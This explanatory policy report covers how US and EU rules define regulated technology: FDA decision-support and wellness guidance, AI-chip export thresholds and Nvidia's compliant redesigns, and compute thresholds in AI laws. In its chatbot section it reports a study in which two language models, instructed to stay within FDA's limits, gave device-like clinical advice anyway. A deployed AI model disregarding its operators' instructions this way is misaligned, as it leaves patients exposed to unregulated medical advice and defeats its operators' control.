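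FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure demands in the FDA's 2022 guidance as virtually impossible to meet, because makers had to explain enough for a clinician to check the output without giving away trade secrets. In the 2026 version, the FDA asks for less technical detail and warns makers against overloading clinicians with information. That should help makers, but they have to judge how much explanation is enough.

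Cooley also objected that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The complaint about the citation is fair, but a weak citation doesn't show that doctors are immune to the bias.

The 2026 revision is also open to criticism for relaxing the rule on single answers. In 2022, FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without checking it. The 2026 text drops that argument and cites no new evidence. FDA also published the revision without first asking for comments, so doctors and patients who agreed with the 2022 rule had no chance to object beforehand.

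### General chatbots have the function without the purpose

The 2026 guidance contains nothing on chatbots, although FDA had announced it as a document about AI. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) gave two popular language models a range of clinical scenarios and told them to stay within FDA's guidelines for software that is not a device. Both readily gave device-like advice anyway.

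The researchers tested whether the models could be induced to give such advice, so the result doesn't measure how often doctors or patients get it in ordinary use. It does show that an instruction is an unreliable way to keep a chatbot inside the exemption. A conventional program can show only the lists its maker designed, but a language model writes free text and can turn a list of possibilities into one firm diagnosis. Both models are now old, and their successors have much more medical knowledge.

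The four criteria may never apply to a general chatbot, however, because they determine whether software with a medical purpose is excluded from the device definition, and software without such a purpose is not covered by that definition to begin with. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes this as a gap through which people already use language models in medicine. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that general models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them that way.

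Suppose a nurse types a patient's temperature, pulse and laboratory results into a general chatbot, which replies that the patient probably has sepsis and needs antibiotics at once. The chatbot has done the same job as the records alarm. The small firm that sells the alarm, which states a narrow purpose and tests for it, must go through FDA, but the chatbot's developer need not, because it made no claims about sepsis.

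Regulators could instead judge chatbots by what they do, but a chatbot uses the same model to discuss sepsis, tax and cooking. FDA, like the EU's court in the Philips case, judges each function of a program separately, and a chatbot has no separate medical module to regulate. Calling the whole product a device would cover a great deal of harmless use. FDA planned to revise its mobile-app guidance in the financial year ending September 2026, and Covington considered that revision the more likely place for rules on consumer tools.

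### WHOOP and the blood-pressure wristband

A dispute between FDA and WHOOP raised the same question of whether a function can establish a purpose that the maker denies. WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep, exercise and recovery. In July 2025 FDA sent the company a warning letter about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP regarded the feature as a wellness function, and the Cures Act excludes software from the device definition if it is for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease.

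According to DLA Piper, FDA's letter to WHOOP cited the company's advertising of "medical-grade health & performance insights" as evidence of a medical purpose. FDA usually relies on the maker's claims in this way. It also made a bolder argument, that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer could not make the feature a wellness product. WHOOP publicly disagreed. If FDA applied the second argument generally, it could regulate a chatbot that names a patient's disease, whatever the developer's terms of use.

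FDA instead moved back towards judging products by their makers' claims. Under its revised wellness guidance, also issued on 6 January 2026, some products with non-invasive sensors can report blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose and still count as wellness products "when such outputs are intended solely for wellness uses". The product must pose a low risk, and its maker may not refer to a specific disease, guide treatment or claim clinical accuracy. The product may suggest that the wearer see a doctor, as long as it does not name a condition, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold.

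DLA Piper notes that FDA still lists blood-pressure monitors as regulated products, so the agency does not seem to have conceded the WHOOP case. But a maker's wording matters more under the new line than it did in the warning letter. Two wristbands with identical sensors could both show a high reading of 165 over 100. If the maker has tested its sensor and tells the wearer that the reading is accurate and too high, the wristband is a device, but if the maker displays the number beside a sleep chart and makes no claim about accuracy, it may be a wellness product. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to tell customers less about a reading that could matter to their health.

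### The attempt to certify firms

FDA had also tried shifting its focus from products to companies. In 2017 it started a precertification pilot, Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson. FDA would assess how well a company designed, tested and monitored its software, and companies that did well could then release lower-risk products after a shorter review or none. This suited software better than a fresh review of each product because developers may update software every few weeks.

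FDA published its findings in September 2022, the same week as its guidance on decision software. It concluded that it could not fully implement the scheme without new legislation. The existing Act attaches its requirements to types of device, so FDA cannot waive review for one company because it is well run while requiring it of a competitor with the same kind of product. The agency had tried to work within the law by using its procedure for new types of low- and moderate-risk device, but few suitable products came through, and any new device category would have been open to every maker, including those FDA had not assessed.

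New legislation would have removed the legal obstacle to certification, but assessing a company might not reveal a problem with its product. A large, experienced company can have good development processes and still release a model that misses most cases at a particular hospital, as the Epic model illustrates. Testing that model on the hospital's own patients revealed the problem. The entity-based triggers in recent AI laws avoid FDA's legal difficulty because legislators wrote the company's characteristics into the statutes.

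## Export limits on AI chips and the chips designed to meet them, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States returned to numerical limits on computing hardware, sixteen years after it last rewrote its formula for measuring computer performance. The new limits applied to the chips that train and run AI models, and were mainly meant to keep the best ones out of China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded to each version of the rule by designing chips just outside its limits for Chinese customers.

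### Two conditions joined by "and"

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. If the result differs by number length, the chip's TPP is the highest result.

The October 2022 rule used almost the same measure, although officials named it only a year later. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could move at least 600 gigabytes (GB) of data a second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that a chip had to meet both conditions. Officials included the links because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow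 links leave the chips waiting. Slow links limited computer clusters in the 1990s for the same reason.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by failing either one. Nvidia slowed the links between chips, and with slow enough links a chip with any TPP would have been exempt. The A800, the version of the A100 for China, kept the full TPP of 4,992, but its link speed was cut from 600 GB a second to 400. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Its version for China, the H800, had the same TPP, but Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 GB a second to 400. (The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives 600 as the original figure for both chips, but that is correct only for the A100.)

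If officials had written "or" instead of "and", the rule would have covered the H800, but it would also have covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300 and no high-speed links to other chips.

Chinese designers also adjusted their products, because the American rules reached foreign factories that made chips for them with American technology. *Chip designers slow down processors to dodge US-China sanctions* (Sevilla, 2022) lists Alibaba and Biren among the companies that slowed their designs. Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to fall below the 2022 limits.

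### What DeepSeek trained on H800s

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that matched leading American models on many tests. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days with every chip running continuously. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of those hours. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the total chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes the price of buying the chips and the cost of earlier experiments.

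DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, to manage traffic between chips, and wrote part of the code for this in the chip's low-level instruction language. A company using H100s would also have to manage this traffic, so the export rule accounts for only some of that 15 percent.

By the time V3 came out, the United States had restricted the H800 for more than a year, but the chips already in China kept working. A one-year gap in the rules can therefore affect the market for as long as the hardware runs.

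### Speed, density and purpose

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* closed the gap. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau believed that chips like the H800 could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The rule dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

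Officials probably also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying slower chips in larger numbers, which meant lowering the limit on chip speed to about 1,600. That limit alone would have covered old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density, meaning speed relative to area, distinguishes these from modern chips, which do more work in the same area. The area includes all logic circuits on the chip made with modern transistors, even those that only store data, but excludes separate memory stacks.

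For a data-centre chip going to China, the 2023 limits worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which the bureau would usually refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which the bureau would usually refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | An expedited licence, with an application at least 25 days before shipment |
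| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | An expedited licence, with an application at least 25 days before shipment |
| Any other combination | | No licence under these limits |

The bureau required only the expedited licence for chips outside data centres, and only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Officials classified a chip by whether its maker had "designed or marketed" it for data centres, judging from features such as high-bandwidth sockets and from the maker's publicity. This is a test of intended use, much like the one for medical devices, in a rule that otherwise consists of numerical thresholds. The RTX 4090 now needed an expedited licence for China, and Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 percent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

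The rule already counted all the chips on one circuit board together, so a maker could not get around it by putting several slow chips on the same board. It did not count separate boards in a data centre together. The bureau also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. CSET notes that the bureau had never used a buyer's headquarters in this way. A headquarters test is harder to escape than a list of named companies. Huawei, for example, was on such a list when it sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. The United States did not list Honor, so Honor could again license American technology.

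Factories that make chips to other companies' designs could not calculate TPP or density from a design file, so the bureau gave them a simpler warning sign. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, the factory had to investigate further.

### How the H20 missed every limit

Nvidia's earlier chips for China, the A800 and H800, both failed the new test. The H800, like the H100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. The A800 was only just over the density limit, at 6.0.

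Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is the same 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The H20 would have needed an expedited licence at a TPP of 2,400, and it fell 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below that threshold. Its density was 9 percent below the limit of 3.2 that applied to chips with a TPP under 2,400.

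The H20 is an H100 with most of its computing cores disabled, and it has 15 percent of the H100's speed. The disabled cores still count towards the chip's area, which lowers its density. A chip of the same speed on 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and needed a licence. Nvidia also announced two smaller chips that fell just below the limits, the L20 with a density of 3.1 and the L2 with a TPP of 1,544.

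| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

The 2023 rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB a second. The rule did not limit memory speed either, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

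Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model. The chip first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill that depends mostly on arithmetic speed. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decoding, and must reread the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read all of it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so for a single user the H20 can write up to 19 percent faster, although its arithmetic is almost seven times slower.

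In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the rules limit, then searched for compliant designs that run language models well. Their best modelled designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding than a restricted chip. These figures are for running models, not training them, and the gains would have been smaller or reversed in a comparison with a faster restricted chip.

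Ning and Wentzlaff recommend limiting a chip's architecture as well as its theoretical speed. The spread in performance among chips that met the same combined limits was up to 42.4 times narrower than under a limit on speed alone. They also suggest defining gaming chips by architectural features that make them poor at AI, which could replace the test of how a maker markets them.

### Limits on memory, and the H20's reversals in 2025

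In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package. Chinese designers need HBM for their own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. The rule covered stacks that move more than 2 GB a second for each square millimetre of their area. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H20, moves about 819 GB a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, more than three times the limit.

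The limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Huawei could not buy HBM3 stacks for its own chips, but Chinese companies could buy the same memory as part of an H20. The limit therefore hindered Chinese chip designers more than Chinese AI companies.

In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20 by informing Nvidia directly that the chip needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. This let officials act quickly against one product, but the published limits did not change, so other companies could not learn the new ones by reading the regulations. Nvidia then designed another data-centre product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its memory reportedly moved 1,398 GB a second, just under a new limit of 1,400.

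According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government reversed itself about three months after stopping the H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate statute bars the bureau from charging fees for licences. China's government then raised security concerns about the H20 and, according to the same report, effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D.

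### Limits drawn around the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell China two much faster chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB a second, the bureau now decides case by case instead of presuming refusal.

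The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and its limits fit them closely. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 percent below the limit, and a memory speed of about 6,000. Nvidia's faster B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a memory speed of 8,000. In 2002 officials likewise set the limit on computers at the rating of one popular server.

A 25 percent tariff introduced the same month was fitted even more closely to the two products. According to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, it covers imported chips in two narrow ranges. One range, which includes the H200, has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000. The other, which includes the MI325X, has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory speed between 5,800 and 6,200. The tariff is probably also how the government can collect its 25 percent without taxing exports.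 A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country as imports.

The exporter must also certify that:

- the exports will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- the total TPP sent to China in a given product will be no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers in that product;
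- the buyer is not a military user and will keep such users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will check every shipment, if only by sampling, against the specifications in the application.

The second condition discourages the redesigns of the previous three years. A chip that Nvidia makes only for China, as it did with the H800 and the H20, has no American sales, so a cap of half those sales allows no exports to China. The exporter must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

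Few H200s had reached China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. China was issuing its own import licences case by case. Each company also had an American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

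### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January in the last days of the Biden administration, controlled AI models as well as chips. It set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and limited the total computing power that many countries could import. It also created item 4E091 on the control list, which covered model weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

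Item 4E091 applied to the weights of private models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It excluded any private model trained with less compute than the largest open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. At the time, no known open model had reached 10^26 FLOP. If a developer had released an open model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, the control would no longer have covered a private model trained with 2×10^26, even though the 10^26 threshold had not changed.

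The exclusion applied the 1979 Act's idea of foreign availability to AI models. Officials had often been slow to raise the limits on computers in the 1990s, whereas this limit would have risen automatically. But it compared models by training compute, which is only a proxy for capability. If an open model trained very efficiently with 5×10^25 FLOP had been as capable as a private model trained with 1.2×10^26, the private model would still have needed a licence, even though foreigners could already download an equally capable model.

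Nobody had to comply with the control because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before compliance was due to begin, that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts were still valid, since some of them only restated older guidance. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that companies still needed licences to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because that requirement predated the framework. The bureau formally deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

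### Computing power for rent

The rule that deleted 4E091 also addressed a gap that CSET had pointed out in 2023. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent time on one from a foreign cloud provider, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau decides these applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

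"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. About 750 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each, reach that limit. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the limit. The rule also adds together the TPP of data centres that are networked to work as one.

Counting the chips' combined computing power closes a gap in the 1990s limits, which buyers could avoid by linking computers that were each below the limit. But a Chinese company could still rent a little under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected providers. Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider separating their computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

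The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, because officials do not see the same national security threat in them. This functional definition is hard to check from outside, because a data centre could use the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. No licence is needed if the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a Chinese customer's design falls below the limits. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027, so some details may change. The main limits from 2023 and the case-by-case policy for the H200 still apply.

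### What the limits cost Chinese buyers

One of the original goals, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, was to impair Chinese AI by "cutting off access to high-end chips". The limits failed to do this. Chinese companies could legally buy A800s from late 2022 and H800s from spring 2023, until the October 2023 rule. They could then buy H20s for more than a year, and now they can buy some H200s. Throughout, they could also rent faster chips abroad. An unknown number of chips were smuggled in as well. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

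The controls may also have strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors, just as earlier controls had encouraged India to build its own supercomputers. James judges that the H200 arrived too late because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. But China had set out to build its own semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the chip limits, so American policy can explain only part of the shift to domestic chips.

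The argument that the limits still worked depends on the lower performance of compliant chips such as the H20. To match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a company would need about 13,700 H20s, which would draw about 5.5 megawatts instead of 1.4 and require far more servers and cables. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

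DeepSeek's V3 is mainly evidence against the 2022 limits, though it is usually cited as evidence that the limits as a whole failed. DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rule allowed at full arithmetic speed and that the 2023 rule would have blocked. The 2022 rule mostly limited the speed of links between chips, and good engineering could make up for much of that loss. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed, which training relies on heavily, and buyers could compensate only by adding more chips. The 2023 rule was much weaker at limiting the use of finished models, because the H20's fast memory made it a good chip for decoding.

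Goodman and colleagues also counted delay and extra cost as success, and the rental limit of November 2026 could have that effect. A company with 750 H200s would need about five months to repeat V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek's own cluster would have taken 57 days. The company would still get the model, and could get it sooner by also renting from a second provider.

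## Training compute as a legal threshold for AI models, 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same number later used in the short-lived control on model weights. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call the order the first working example of a compute threshold. Within a year, the European Union adopted a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's legislature passed a bill that used 10^26.

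### A definition and three numbers in Executive Order 14110

The order was about "dual-use foundation models". Its definition, reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, covers models trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. The models must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

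This is a functional definition, but unlike the definition of a medical device it ignores what the maker intends. It depends on what the model can do, which a company cannot know before training. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions, and until it did, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations;
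- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, if its machines had links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and ten A100 chips running for a year would roughly reach it. Reaching the cluster threshold required about 101,000 H100s, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. The cluster threshold counted linked machines together, unlike the computer thresholds of the 1990s, but only within one data centre. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would not have had to report them.

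Companies with models above the limits had to report to the government their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A crude threshold was easier to defend because a developer whose harmless model was covered by mistake only had to do some paperwork.

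President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Three days later he told officials to look for actions taken under it that conflicted with his policy, according to The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). In 2026 a new order, 14409, created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aim as more voluntary oversight of advanced models, without formal licensing.

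### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI according to their risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act therefore defines AI systems by function and applies a technical threshold to the models underlying them.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product covered by certain European safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. A class IIa medical program meets this test because a notified body must certify it, while a class I program does not. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and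 deciding who can get a loan.

Intended purpose decides most of these cases. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how a 2026 amendment extended this approach to safety components. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to save electricity has no such purpose, but it still counts as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger passengers. Because this second test depends on consequences, the maker cannot avoid it by changing the documentation.

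A system on the Annex III list can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must intend it for one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

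The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A firm that sells software for copying qualifications from job applications into a table can argue that the software performs a narrow procedural task. If the firm adds a score predicting how well each applicant would perform, the software is profiling people and cannot be exempted, whatever purpose the firm states.

No authority checks the provider's argument before sale. The provider assesses its own system, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the document. The law firm Freshfields calls this a "filter mechanism" through which providers declare their own systems not to be high-risk. This resembles the self-certification of European medical software before Rule 11, except that regulators can see in the database who has used the exemption.

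Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption is narrow. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot leave the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This rules out the kind of exemption that FDA's 1989 draft based on "competent human intervention". The guidelines also limit exemptions for parts of a system. Freshfields explains that a component may stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A firm that split its recruitment tool into a reader and a ranker would struggle to exempt the reader, because the ranker depends on it.

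### Systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

For general-purpose models, Article 51 combines a standard with a rule, as described earlier. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's introductory explanation, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The compute total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, which made counting harder than the drafters probably expected.

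The most advanced models improve every year, so the capability level the recital describes rises while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, when public estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about that figure. The presumption would still cover a model trained with that much compute today, even if a dozen others were far more capable.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that they will meet it, which can be before training starts. They may argue in the notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission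 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The accounting group whose invoice reader took 2×10^26 FLOP to train could find it hard to rebut the presumption. Limiting the product to reading invoices does not help if the underlying model can write working attack code. If the group had trained the model almost entirely on invoices, its rebuttal should succeed.

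The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, training compute, the types of input and output, results on capability tests, reach in the European market, and the number of registered end users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 business users in the EU have access to the model, but this presumption covers only the market-reach criterion, and the annex does not weight the seven. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

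Designation would cover a small but dangerous general-purpose model that the threshold misses, though it may not cover the university spin-off's biology model. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input, but the chapter applies only to general-purpose models, and a model that handles only genetic sequences may not be one.

The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

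### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules shortly before the first of them would have started.

| Rules | What decides coverage | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Use | 2 February 2025 | In force; a ban on "nudification" apps followed on 2 December 2026 |
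| General-purpose models | Compute, capability or a Commission decision | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Mainly intended purpose | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Intended purpose, effects of failure and product law | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

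The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

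The EU delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards, which set out how providers can meet duties such as managing data quality, were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the high-risk definition, with practical examples, and lawyers were still discussing a draft in May.

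A numerical threshold needs less explanation than a list of uses, which may have helped the general-purpose rules start on time. But fewer companies had to prepare for those rules, and a voluntary code of practice stood in for standards, so the difference in scope rules can't fully explain the timing.

The postponement has a side effect also seen with Rule 11. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years if its design changes little. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

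### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. These duties would have gone much further than the executive order's reporting requirements.

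The cost condition was meant to reassure small companies. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that its computing was free. In 2024 the two conditions covered nearly the same training runs. An H100 at full speed needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At half that speed, it needs 56 million hours, which cost $112 million at $2 an hour.

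The bill's compute and cost thresholds would soon have diverged. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, its usual rate, a training run at the compute threshold would cost about $56 million in 2026, and the bill would cover only models above roughly 1.8×10^26 operations. By 2030 the effective limit would be about 7×10^26. The cost condition would thus have raised the limit automatically, whereas officials in the 1990s had to raise theirs manually.

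The bill also told a state agency to reset the compute threshold from 2027, but it covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the agency could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, yet a model at that level would cost far less than $100 million and stay outside the law. In practice, the agency could narrow the rule but not broaden it. The October 2022 chip rule also required a chip to meet two conditions, but a chip designer could easily avoid meeting one of them, whereas a developer cannot easily cut the cost of training without cutting the compute.

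Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards even to basic functions of a large model.

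The governor objected that the threshold missed dangerous small models and covered large models even in low-risk uses. The first objection is valid, as the biology model shows, but it is a reason to add a rule for small models, not to exempt large ones. The second amounts to a preference for a functional definition like the EU's list of uses. That works for loan decisions, where the harm comes from the setting, but it works badly for the harms covered by SB 1047, because a regulator could not list in advance the settings in which someone might use a chatbot to plan a biological attack. A year later, California used the 10^26 threshold again in SB 53.

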